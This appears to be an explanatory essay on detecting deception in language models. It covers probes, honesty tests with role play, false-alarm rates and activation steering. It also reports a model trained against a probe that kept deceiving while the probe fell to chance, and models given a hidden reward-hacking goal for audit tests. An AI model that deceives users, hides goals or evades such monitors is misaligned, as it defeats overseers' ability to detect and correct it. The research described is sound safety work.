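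A model's deceptive response may be a reflex, and a probe that detects the reflex may not detect strategic deception. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, which fools predators, but unlike a poker player who bluffs, it probably has no plan to influence what they think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model can infer about Alice's beliefs and see whether its answers change accordingly.

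Role play is another difficulty. One prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, which the test labels as dishonest. But it also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze, as a novelist would. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly found them implausible compared with prompts from real users, though the researchers note that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

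Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be an honest mistake, but a researcher who knows that Gemini normally identifies itself correctly would label it a lie. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it stop.

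We infer what someone believes partly from what they want. We can guess why a dog sits next to an unattended plate because we know that dogs like food. This is harder with a language model because we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to mislead the user is a fairly clear label for deception. But a probe that passes a test with those labels may be detecting talk about deception, and it could miss a model that deceives without writing down a plan.

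Faulty labels of this kind could explain some of the probes' mistakes. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study by Parrack and others in which probes flagged innocent fiction and role play as deceptive. Such false alarms would make a probe hard to use, because deception is likely to be rare. If 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those while flagging 1% of the honest ones, then 100,000 responses will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

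Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet show that a deception probe works on strategic deception, because the necessary examples are missing. They don't say that deception probes can't work.

### Why models are easier to study than brains

In other respects, a model is a much better subject than a person in a scanner. Researchers can record every activation exactly. If they run the same model on the same text again, they get practically the same activations, so the signal's reliability is close to 1.

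This makes the reliability check less useful, since even an area under the curve of 0.999 would pass it. It is more useful to check whether an easy cue, such as the wording of an instruction, could have produced that score.

Researchers can also intervene directly through activation steering, adding a pattern to the activations while the model is writing and observing how its answers change. If adding the pattern that a deception probe detects makes the model lie more, and a control pattern of the same strength doesn't, the pattern influences lying. Brain stimulation can't target a pattern this precisely. A negative result is still ambiguous because networks often have several pathways that can produce the same behavior, so removing one may change nothing, as in the system with two components.

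Models can also be harder to study than brains, because researchers can train them against the detector. Kumar describes an experiment in which Gupta and Jenner (2025) penalized a model during training whenever a probe gave it a high score. The model kept giving deceptive answers, and the probe's performance fell to chance. According to Kumar, it is still unknown whether a new probe trained on the altered model would find the signal again.

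### Planting a goal to see whether anyone finds it

Researchers can train a secret motive into a model and then test whether a method finds it. They can't do the same with a human volunteer, because they couldn't be sure that the motive took hold. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams of investigators who didn't know the objective then examined the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026).

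This is a much stronger test than labeling role play, because the researchers knew what they had trained the model to do. But the test is small. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 19% to 99%, and all four studied the same model. The teams used various auditing tools, so their success doesn't show that an internal signal alone would have been enough.

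*Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures what a tool adds by comparing how well one AI agent predicts a model's behavior with the tool and how well another does without it.

Researchers who plant a goal in a model still have to check that the model has acquired it. They often plant beliefs by training a model on invented documents that describe a world where the belief is true. Smith and colleagues cite a study which found that this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm it by asking. But if they don't, the model may reveal the belief when asked, and finding it will be too easy to be a useful test. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different advice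 even if it never mentions this.

A planted goal may not resemble one that a model develops during ordinary training. Researchers usually add the planted goal at the end, by briefly training the model on a narrow set of examples. This may leave a more obvious or more isolated trace than a goal that formed gradually alongside everything else the model learned. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily researchers can detect a planted behavior depends strongly on the training method used to plant it. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool's success on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

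Most studies haven't measured how natural their models with planted behaviors are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should reliably show the planted behavior and keep the original model's abilities. It lists what earlier studies reported, including how natural the model's activations looked. For Marks and colleagues, it lists only a measurement of how often the model showed the behavior.

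A partial check would be to plant the same goal in models using several training methods, develop a probe on the models from all but one method, and test it on the models from the remaining one. A probe that failed only because the goal was planted differently would be unlikely to detect a goal that nobody planted.
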